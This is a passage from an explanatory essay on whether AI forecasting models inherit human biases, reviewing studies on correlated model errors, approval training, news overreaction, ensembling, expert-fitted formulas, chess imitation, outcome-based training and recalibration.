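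Bini and colleagues showed each model a chart of 40 past values and asked for forecasts, then revealed the next value and asked again, for five rounds. They calculated the persistence implied by the forecasts. The large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were close to rational when forecasting one step ahead, while smaller ones overestimated persistence, as people do. When forecasting five steps ahead, the large models overestimated it too, especially when the true persistence was low.

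The study's measure of persistence exaggerates the difference between short and long forecasts. Suppose ρ is 0, so the current value doesn't help predict future ones, but a model's five-step forecast is 5% of the current value. The implied persistence is the fifth root of 0.05, which is 0.55. If ρ is 0.8, the right forecast is 33% of the current value, and raising it by the same five percentage points gives an implied persistence of only 0.82. A small forecast error can therefore produce a big gap in implied persistence, although the large models' bias in long forecasts was statistically significant.

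When Bini and colleagues told the large models that each series followed an equation of this form, with a fixed ρ between 0 and 1, the models' one-step forecasts became more biased. The same information had made no difference to human forecasters in the original experiment, so the models did not simply copy this error from people.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated which stage of training biases come from. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instruction data that developers had used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each model on each set three times, with different random settings, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. A score of 1 means the full human-like bias, 0 means no bias and −1 means the opposite bias.

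Itzhak and colleagues found that models' bias scores depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data used to fine-tune it, which suggests that instruction data was not the main cause of the biases. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

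Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups still overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the experiment doesn't show that human text caused the difference. Showing that would require pretraining the same model on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues considered but judged too expensive.

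Some results on belief bias don't look like inheritance. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether its logic is valid. On a test that used valid arguments, the pretrained versions of T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero. After each model's original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50, a strong human-like bias, but OLMo scored −0.32, the opposite of the human error.

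None of these experiments isolated the effect of training on approval. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) did so in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by comparing versions of a model from before and after that training. They asked copies of each version the same quiz questions, many of them about common misconceptions, and checked whether the copies got the same ones wrong. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the correlation between the copies' errors rose from 0.56 before the training to 0.80 after. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, even though accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%.

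Approval training thus made copies of a model agree more, including when they were wrong, as expected from the formula for π(y). But Begin and colleagues compared the copies only with one another, so they did not show that the errors had become more human. A second pair of models showed a similar rise in agreement after training on preferences from an AI system instead of people, so convergence doesn't require human raters.

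### News, rumour and recency

A forecaster that searches the web can also pick up human errors after training. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from forecasting sites, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question was asked.

One model correctly predicted, without access to news, that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. When given headlines about record highs, it changed its answer. In another case, a model correctly forecast that US tariffs on China were unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, then reversed its forecast when given speculation that they were likely to exceed that level.

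People also overreact to recent news and rumours, so these mistakes look like human ones. A third mistake looks less familiar: a model with news snippets was asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, and it took the name to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show.

Averaged across the four models, accuracy over all six categories fell only slightly with news, from 64% to 62%. It fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology, but rose from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sport. Each category had only 25 questions, so chance could explain many of these changes.

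The paper's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. It lists GPT-4.1 as 88% accurate on geopolitics without news, with a Brier score of 0.40. If a model's probabilities agree with its yes-or-no answers, a right answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so a model with 88% accuracy can score no worse than 0.34. The scoring probably treated the model's confidence in some "no" answers as the probability of "yes".

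In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested ten models on 150 markets from the betting exchange Kalshi, at five points in each market's life. Web search improved every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. The largest harm they describe was to GPT-5.2 on politics, where its Brier score was 0.5% worse than the market's without search and 48% worse with it.

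### Three models with similar errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint by Spiro (2026), is the most direct study of whether models share human forecasters' errors. It uses 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each question, without web search, and subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each probability to get a signed error.

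The models' errors were highly correlated, at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". The preprint cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people for comparison, but that range comes from a 2014 paper, published before Metaculus existed.

Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three answered correctly and very confidently, and the average correlation was 0.78. This check is imperfect because it also removes easy questions and keeps any leaked ones that at least one model missed. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used a stricter method, keeping only questions that resolved after every model's training ended. The apparent advantage of leading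 models over small ones then shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%.

Spiro's preprint also looks for signs that the models had influenced people. For 179 questions open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it compares the Metaculus crowd's forecast before the launch with its forecast about two months after. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards the eventual outcome. After Spiro adjusted for that, a model forecast 10 points above the crowd's was associated with an extra rise of only 0.23 points in the crowd's forecast, which was not statistically significant.

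The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Its 95% confidence interval suggests that any effect was modest, at most about 0.7 points for each 10-point gap. But the test is weak evidence about influence today, because forecasters in early 2023 could not have consulted GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not yet released, and few had had time to make a habit of using ChatGPT.

### Shared ignorance

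Two forecasters' signed errors can be highly correlated even if the forecasters share no bias. For example, two people who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, so their errors will have a correlation of 1.

The correlation arises because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose 40% of questions resolve yes, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, without reading the questions or consulting each other, and each one's forecasts have a variance of 0.07. Each forecaster's errors then have a variance of 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, and the part they share is 0.24. The correlation is

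0.24 ÷ 0.31 = 0.77,

which matches Spiro's average, although the two forecasters have nothing in common.

Spiro's models were better than random, and their errors had a variance of only about 0.16. But shared ignorance could produce the same correlation without any shared bias. Let P be the true probability of an event given what all the models know, and suppose each model's forecast is P plus an independent mistake of its own. The correlation between their errors is then u/(u + v), where u is the average of P(1 − P) and v is the variance of the mistakes. If u is 0.123 and v is 0.037, the total is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.77. Each model's own mistakes would typically be about 19 percentage points.

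The Metaculus crowd's results make this explanation plausible. The crowd's Brier score was 0.084, while the best model's was 0.161. People could read the news while the questions were open, but the models had to answer from memory, so all three models probably lacked much of the same information.

The models all overestimated the chance of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Caution could explain this too. If 40% of questions resolve yes, someone who always says 50% overestimates by 10 points. The direction of the error also depends on the questions. GPT-4o leaned towards yes on Metaculus but strongly towards no in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). Another model in that paper leaned even more strongly towards yes. If every model had inherited the same general optimism from human text, they should have leaned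 the same way.

### The resemblance to human forecasters

Spiro's case for inheritance depends on comparing errors by topic. The preprint averages the signed errors in each of five categories, separately for the models and the Metaculus crowd, and splits the crowd's errors by whether the question resolved before or after ChatGPT. The table gives the averages in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets. A positive figure means that, on average, the forecasts gave yes too high a probability.

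| Category | Models | Crowd before ChatGPT | Crowd after ChatGPT |
|--|--|--|--|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16) | −8.1 (8) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31) | +2.7 (15) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34) | +16.8 (6) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20) | +1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

Across the categories, the models' bias correlated with the crowd's earlier bias at 0.87 and with its later bias at −0.28. The earlier bias can't have come from ChatGPT, so Spiro concludes that the models learned it from the same media and public discussion that shaped the forecasters' views.

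A correlation across five points is weak evidence. Its p-value is 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Removing technology, a category with 16 earlier questions, lowers the correlation from 0.87 to about 0.55. Spiro also found that the change from 0.87 to −0.28 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). The preprint calls the analysis suggestive.

The shared outcomes also complicate this comparison. If 40% of technology questions usually resolve yes, chance alone will typically move the proportion in a sample of 16 by about 12 percentage points. An unusually low proportion makes both the crowd and the models look too optimistic. The table gives one figure per category for the models, apparently covering both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier period. The models' figures therefore share more outcomes with the crowd's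 earlier bias than with its later bias, which could help explain why they are closer to the earlier bias.

The models may also have copied human forecasts directly, a leak that Paleka and colleagues warn about. A model trained on old Metaculus pages could repeat the crowd's errors on those questions without having learned any general human bias.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that newer models and human traders make fairly different errors. The researchers hid the market prices from the models, then correlated the size of each model's errors with the size of the market's, and found correlations from 0.19 to 0.41. Scoring both against the same outcomes tends to raise these correlations. For example, 27% of the questions resolved yes, and two forecasters who always said 27% would have a correlation of 1.

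Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts sometimes differed from the market's probability by more than 20 points. When the market's probability was close to 50%, Claude's forecast was better in 81% of 68 such cases. When the market's probability was close to 0% or 100%, Claude's was better in only 20% of 81. Some of these cases are repeated forecasts for the same market, so they are not all independent. Low correlations don't rule out a small inherited bias, because the models' own mistakes could hide it.

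### How to test for inheritance

Researchers could improve on Spiro's comparison using existing data. They could measure the crowd's bias on a random half of the questions in each category and the models' bias on the other half, so that the two measurements would not share outcomes. They would need far more than five categories, and questions that resolved after the models' training. Even then, a strong resemblance might not mean the models inherited the crowd's bias, because cautious people and cautious models would both overestimate in categories where most answers are no.

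Showing inheritance requires an experiment that changes what people write while keeping the facts the same. Researchers could invent reports on thousands of fictional railway lines, 40% of which open on time, and add forecasts by fictional commentators. In one version of the text the commentators would give an average chance of 20%, in another 40% and in a third 70%. The researchers would train identical models on each version and ask them about new lines. If c is the commentators' average and f is the model's forecast, then

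f = 0.4 + b(c − 0.4),

where b is the share of the commentators' error that the model inherits. A model that learned only from the outcomes would have b = 0, and one that repeated the commentators would have b = 1. If the commentators said 70% and the model said 46%, b would be 0.2.

Shared ignorance could not explain a positive b, because all the models would have the same facts. Luck in the outcomes would not affect the result either, because the test compares forecasts with a known frequency. Repeating the test after training on human approval would show whether that training strengthens the bias. A result from fictional railways might not carry over to elections, so a further test would be to pretrain one model on real news with the commentary and another on the same news without it, then compare their forecasts of later events.

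### Averaging forecasts with shared errors

Correlated errors limit what a forecaster can gain by combining models, whatever the cause. Suppose k forecasts have errors with the same variance s² and the same correlation r between each pair. The variance of their sum has k terms of s² and k(k − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance falls to s²/k. If r is above 0, the variance cannot fall below rs², however many forecasts go into the average.

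With Spiro's correlation of 0.77, averaging three models reduces the variance by only 15%, as much as averaging 1.18 independent forecasters would. Spiro gives about 1.3 instead of 1.18, but 1.3 (1/0.77) is the limit as the number of models grows. This calculation covers only variance, and averaging also doesn't remove any bias towards yes that the models share.

Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.70 between copies of a single model on their quiz questions, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not clearly improve accuracy. The correlation between different model families was 0.40. By the same formula, three models from different families are equivalent to 1.67 independent forecasters, more than any number of copies of one model.

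Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a related result that holds for any set of forecasts. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose two models give 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by 0.01, the variance of the two forecasts.

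Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix used four models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it reduced the mix's accuracy the most, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models in the mix. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The researchers chose and scored the best mix on the same questions, so part of its lead may be luck.

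A forecaster can also learn from past questions how much weight to give each model. Douven did this with 15 models and tested the weighted combination on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training ended. It had a better Brier score than any single model. But disagreement helps only if the models are also accurate. Lee and colleagues tested ten models. Intellect-3's errors were the least correlated with the market's, but its forecasts were among the worst.

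## When a model outperforms the people it learned from

A model that learns from people who make mistakes can still outperform them. An expert's judgements reflect both her knowledge and lapses that vary from day to day, and a model that imitates her can learn the knowledge without the lapses. It cannot correct a mistake that she makes every time, or that everyone makes, unless it learns from something besides human judgement.

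### Formulas fitted to experts

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He chose the weights that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses.

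The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. Of the 29 formulas, 25 outperformed the psychologist they imitated. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they did better in 72% of the comparisons.

The formula's correlation with the diagnoses is

G × Rₑ = 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31,

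where Rₑ is the correlation that the best possible formula of this kind would achieve, and G measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that best one. The psychologist's own ratings followed her formula imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.77, which reduces 0.31 to 0.24. She gained back about 0.05 through insights that a weighted sum can't express, but that was less than her inconsistency had cost her.

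Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to the average no longer helped (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

Nine years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes questioned how much expertise these formulas contain. He and Bernard Corrigan had replaced the weights in five studies with random ones, keeping only whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction. They also tried equal weights. The table shows each method's average correlation with the truth.

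| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to drawn shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

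Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better than both. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which variables matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. The formulas therefore improved on the experts mainly by adding up the right information the same way every time.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the formulas fitted to their predictions were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined many such studies and also found the formulas more successful than the judges, especially when the right answer could be measured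 objectively.

Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning that if the judges all misunderstand how much a piece of information matters, a formula fitted to their judgements will misuse it in the same way. The warning applies equally to language models.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in the kind of neural network that language models use. They trained three networks to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess, written out as text. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. These games were the networks' only source of information about the board and the rules.

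A network of this kind gives each possible move a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature τ, a move with probability p is chosen with a probability proportional to

p^(1/τ).

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. At a temperature of 1, it plays them at those rates. At 0.1, it plays the first about 79% of the time and the third less than 1%, and at 0.001 it practically always plays the first.

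Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simple assumptions, a perfect imitator playing at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher. If every teacher contributes equally to every position, the imitator's expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best teacher's. At a low temperature, the imitator instead plays the move its teachers favour most, in effect taking a majority vote. A weak player who usually sees the right move but sometimes blunders will therefore lose to a network that has learned from many players like him, provided that they blunder in different ways. He will also lose to a network that has learned only from him if his blunders are random, which is close to what Goldberg found.

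At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1450 should take about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. Most of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding mistakes at a few critical moments.

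The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors do not explain the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. As evidence, they found that stronger players' moves varied less in the same position, though they could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endings. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

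### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

The results depend on whether the teachers' mistakes are independent. Suppose many judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. A model that learned from all of the judges and gave their most common answer would be far more accurate than any one of them.

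Now suppose that 60% of the judges believe the same false thing. The majority is then wrong no matter how many judges there are. A model that imitated them exactly would repeat the mistake 60% of the time, and lowering its temperature to 0.1 would raise that to about 98%. A low temperature therefore makes shared mistakes like this one more frequent, even though it removes scattered ones.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied ways around this using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, so the model could not already know the answers. In the simplest test, each expert was right about 20% of the facts and made random claims about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the true answer recurred across experts while the false ones varied.

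A model can also be right where most of the people it learned from are wrong, if those who know the subject write more about it. Suppose 60 people share a mistake and write one article each, while 40 people know the truth and write two each. The training data then contains 80 correct articles and 60 wrong ones, so at a low temperature the model gives the right answer. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on data from enough specialists came close to perfect accuracy even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts. However, the experiment seems to have created wrong beliefs by substituting random names, so it provides little evidence about cases where most people make the same mistake.

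Third, a model can combine facts even if no single teacher knew all of them. One expert might know where a person was born, and another might know what language people speak there. The model correctly answered 34% of questions that needed two such facts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Letting it name the connecting fact first raised its accuracy to more than 60%.

A language model forecasting an election might benefit in all three ways. It can average out the quirks of individual commentators, give more weight to specialists who write a great deal, and combine a poll with a fact about turnout. But if nearly all commentators expect the polls to be accurate and the polls are wrong, none of this will help, because correcting a widely shared mistake requires evidence of what happened.

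### Learning games without human data

Game-playing programs trained by self-play are the clearest examples of learning from results instead of opinions. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and at first played almost at random. It played millions of games against itself and used the results to improve both its choice of moves and its estimates of who was winning. Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Because AlphaZero saw no human games, it could not have inherited human players' shared beliefs about which moves are good.

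Self-play works for chess because the rules determine who has won, so the program can generate as many correctly scored games as it needs. An election forecaster cannot do the same, because the voters in any election it simulated would behave as its designers assumed, and practice would teach it only about those assumptions. Learned weather simulators avoid most human opinion by training on measurements, and new measurements arrive every few hours. Developers have to find the outcomes of political and economic questions one at a time.

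### Training forecasters on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, had two models with 14 billion parameters each write two forecasts per question, each with an argument. They then trained each model to prefer whichever forecast had come closer to the outcome. This is the same method as training on human approval, but with outcomes in place of human ratings. In a backtest on later questions, the trained models were 7% to 10% more accurate than the original models and than models given the same training on randomised outcomes. The comparison with randomised outcomes shows that the models learned from the real outcomes, and not just from practice at writing forecasts.

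But preferring the closer forecast can encourage overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, then seven times out of ten a forecast of 100% will be closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70%. Rewarding forecasts by a proper score, such as the Brier score, avoids this.

Later projects rewarded forecasts with scores of this kind. Lightning Rod trained Foresight-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on past questions whose outcomes were known. On Metaculus questions held back from training, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times its size without this training. That was also a backtest, but Foresight-32B later reached first place in the sports section of Prophet Arena, a live contest.

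*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on questions generated from the news. Tested on news from May to August 2025, after its training material ended, it matched some much larger commercial models, though not the best ones. The test again used past events, so the developers replaced live web searches with a stored collection of news articles to keep the answers from leaking.

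Mantic, the forecasting company, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on outcomes and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always giving 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This put it level with Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model. The trained model was also one of the four in the company's best mix, described earlier, which suggests that its errors differed somewhat from those of the other three. Mantic's systems have ranked highly in live tournaments, but they may not have used this model.

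Training on outcomes therefore makes small models better forecasters. The evidence that it removes human errors from their forecasts is weaker, because these studies mainly compared models with other models and did not measure shared human biases before and after training. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to state probabilities better, which doesn't require knowing more about the world.

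### Recalibrating forecasts

Developers can correct a model's stated probabilities without retraining it. In the usual method, called Platt scaling, they look at the model's past forecasts and choose two numbers, a and b, that would have made them fit the outcomes best. They then adjust each new forecast by the rule

new odds = eᵇ × (old odds)ᵃ.

If a is 1.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and one of 30% becomes 22%, which helps a model whose forecasts are too close to 50%. If a is 1 and b is −0.4, a forecast of 50% becomes 40%, which helps a model whose forecasts tend to be too high.

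In 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tested a forecasting system on 177 past Metaculus questions. Platt scaling improved its Brier score from 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952, to 0.0934, slightly better. But the team did not apply the same scaling to the crowd's forecasts, and search results with wrong dates may have leaked some of the answers. When Danny Halawi, another researcher, informally tested the system on different questions, he could not reproduce the result.

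Better evidence comes from Metaculus, which applied Platt scaling to forecasts that bots had made live in the first half of 2025. The average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016, a statistically significant change (p = 0.0005). Metaculus rescaled the forecasts after the tournaments, so the correction itself was not tested live.

Recalibration can remove a general bias towards yes, but not a bias about one subject. If a model's forecasts are much too optimistic about technology and only slightly too optimistic about geopolitics, a single correction will leave errors in both. Recalibration also never changes the order of the forecasts, so if the model wrongly ranks one event as more likely than another, that error will remain.

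### Telling models to avoid bias

An even easier remedy would be to tell the model about human biases and ask it to avoid them. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 prompts, including three that warned against specific biases, with a plain request for a probability. They tested four models on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

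| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Adjusted p-value |
|--|--|--|
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 | 0.997 |
| Avoid round numbers | +0.011 | 0.774 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | under 0.001 |
| Propose, evaluate and select forecasts | +0.033 | under 0.001 |

A positive change means worse forecasts, so the warnings did not help. This isn't surprising for the overconfidence warning, because the forecasts were already cautious, averaging only 13 percentage points from 50% with the plain request. The two harmful prompts moved the average forecast further from 50% than the models' knowledge apparently justified. Asking about the frequency of similar events gave the best result, an improvement of 0.014, but this could easily have been chance after allowing for the number of prompts tested. A second study, which included the early reasoning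 models o1 and o1-mini, found no prompt that reliably helped. Newer models might respond differently.

In a more elaborate attempt, Metaculus used software to search for a prompt that would bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the human crowd's. The new prompt did so, but it did not make the model better at predicting events. In a live tournament in autumn 2025, it scored an average of 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while the original prompt scored 4.71. Metaculus has not tested why, but the crowd's forecasts may have been out of date when the software used them.

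### What outcomes cannot teach

Some events are too rare for a model to learn their probability from outcomes. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a model gives it 2%. The model's expected Brier score is only (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001, worse than that of a correct forecast, while the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.002. It would take about 1,600 independent questions for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections. A developer can write thousands of questions about one election, but their answers depend heavily on who wins, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent questions.

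Slow events are hard to learn from even if they are common. A question about 2050 provides no outcome to learn from until 2050. Developers could use ten-year questions from 2016 instead, but a current model has read about much of what happened since. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% performance gap between models told to ignore what they knew about past events and models that did not know about them. Pretraining a model only on text written before 2016 would be cleaner, but would leave it with less to learn from.

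A model trained on outcomes can also pick up a human bias from the choice of questions. Suppose a program reads the news and writes questions such as "Will this minister resign by Friday?" Since events are more likely to be reported if they happen, 80% of the questions might resolve yes even if only 5% of ministers facing calls to resign do so within a week. The model would then learn to expect far too many resignations, even though every answer in its training data was correct. Developers could avoid this by asking the same question about every minister every week, but this only works for events that someone records even when they don't make the news.
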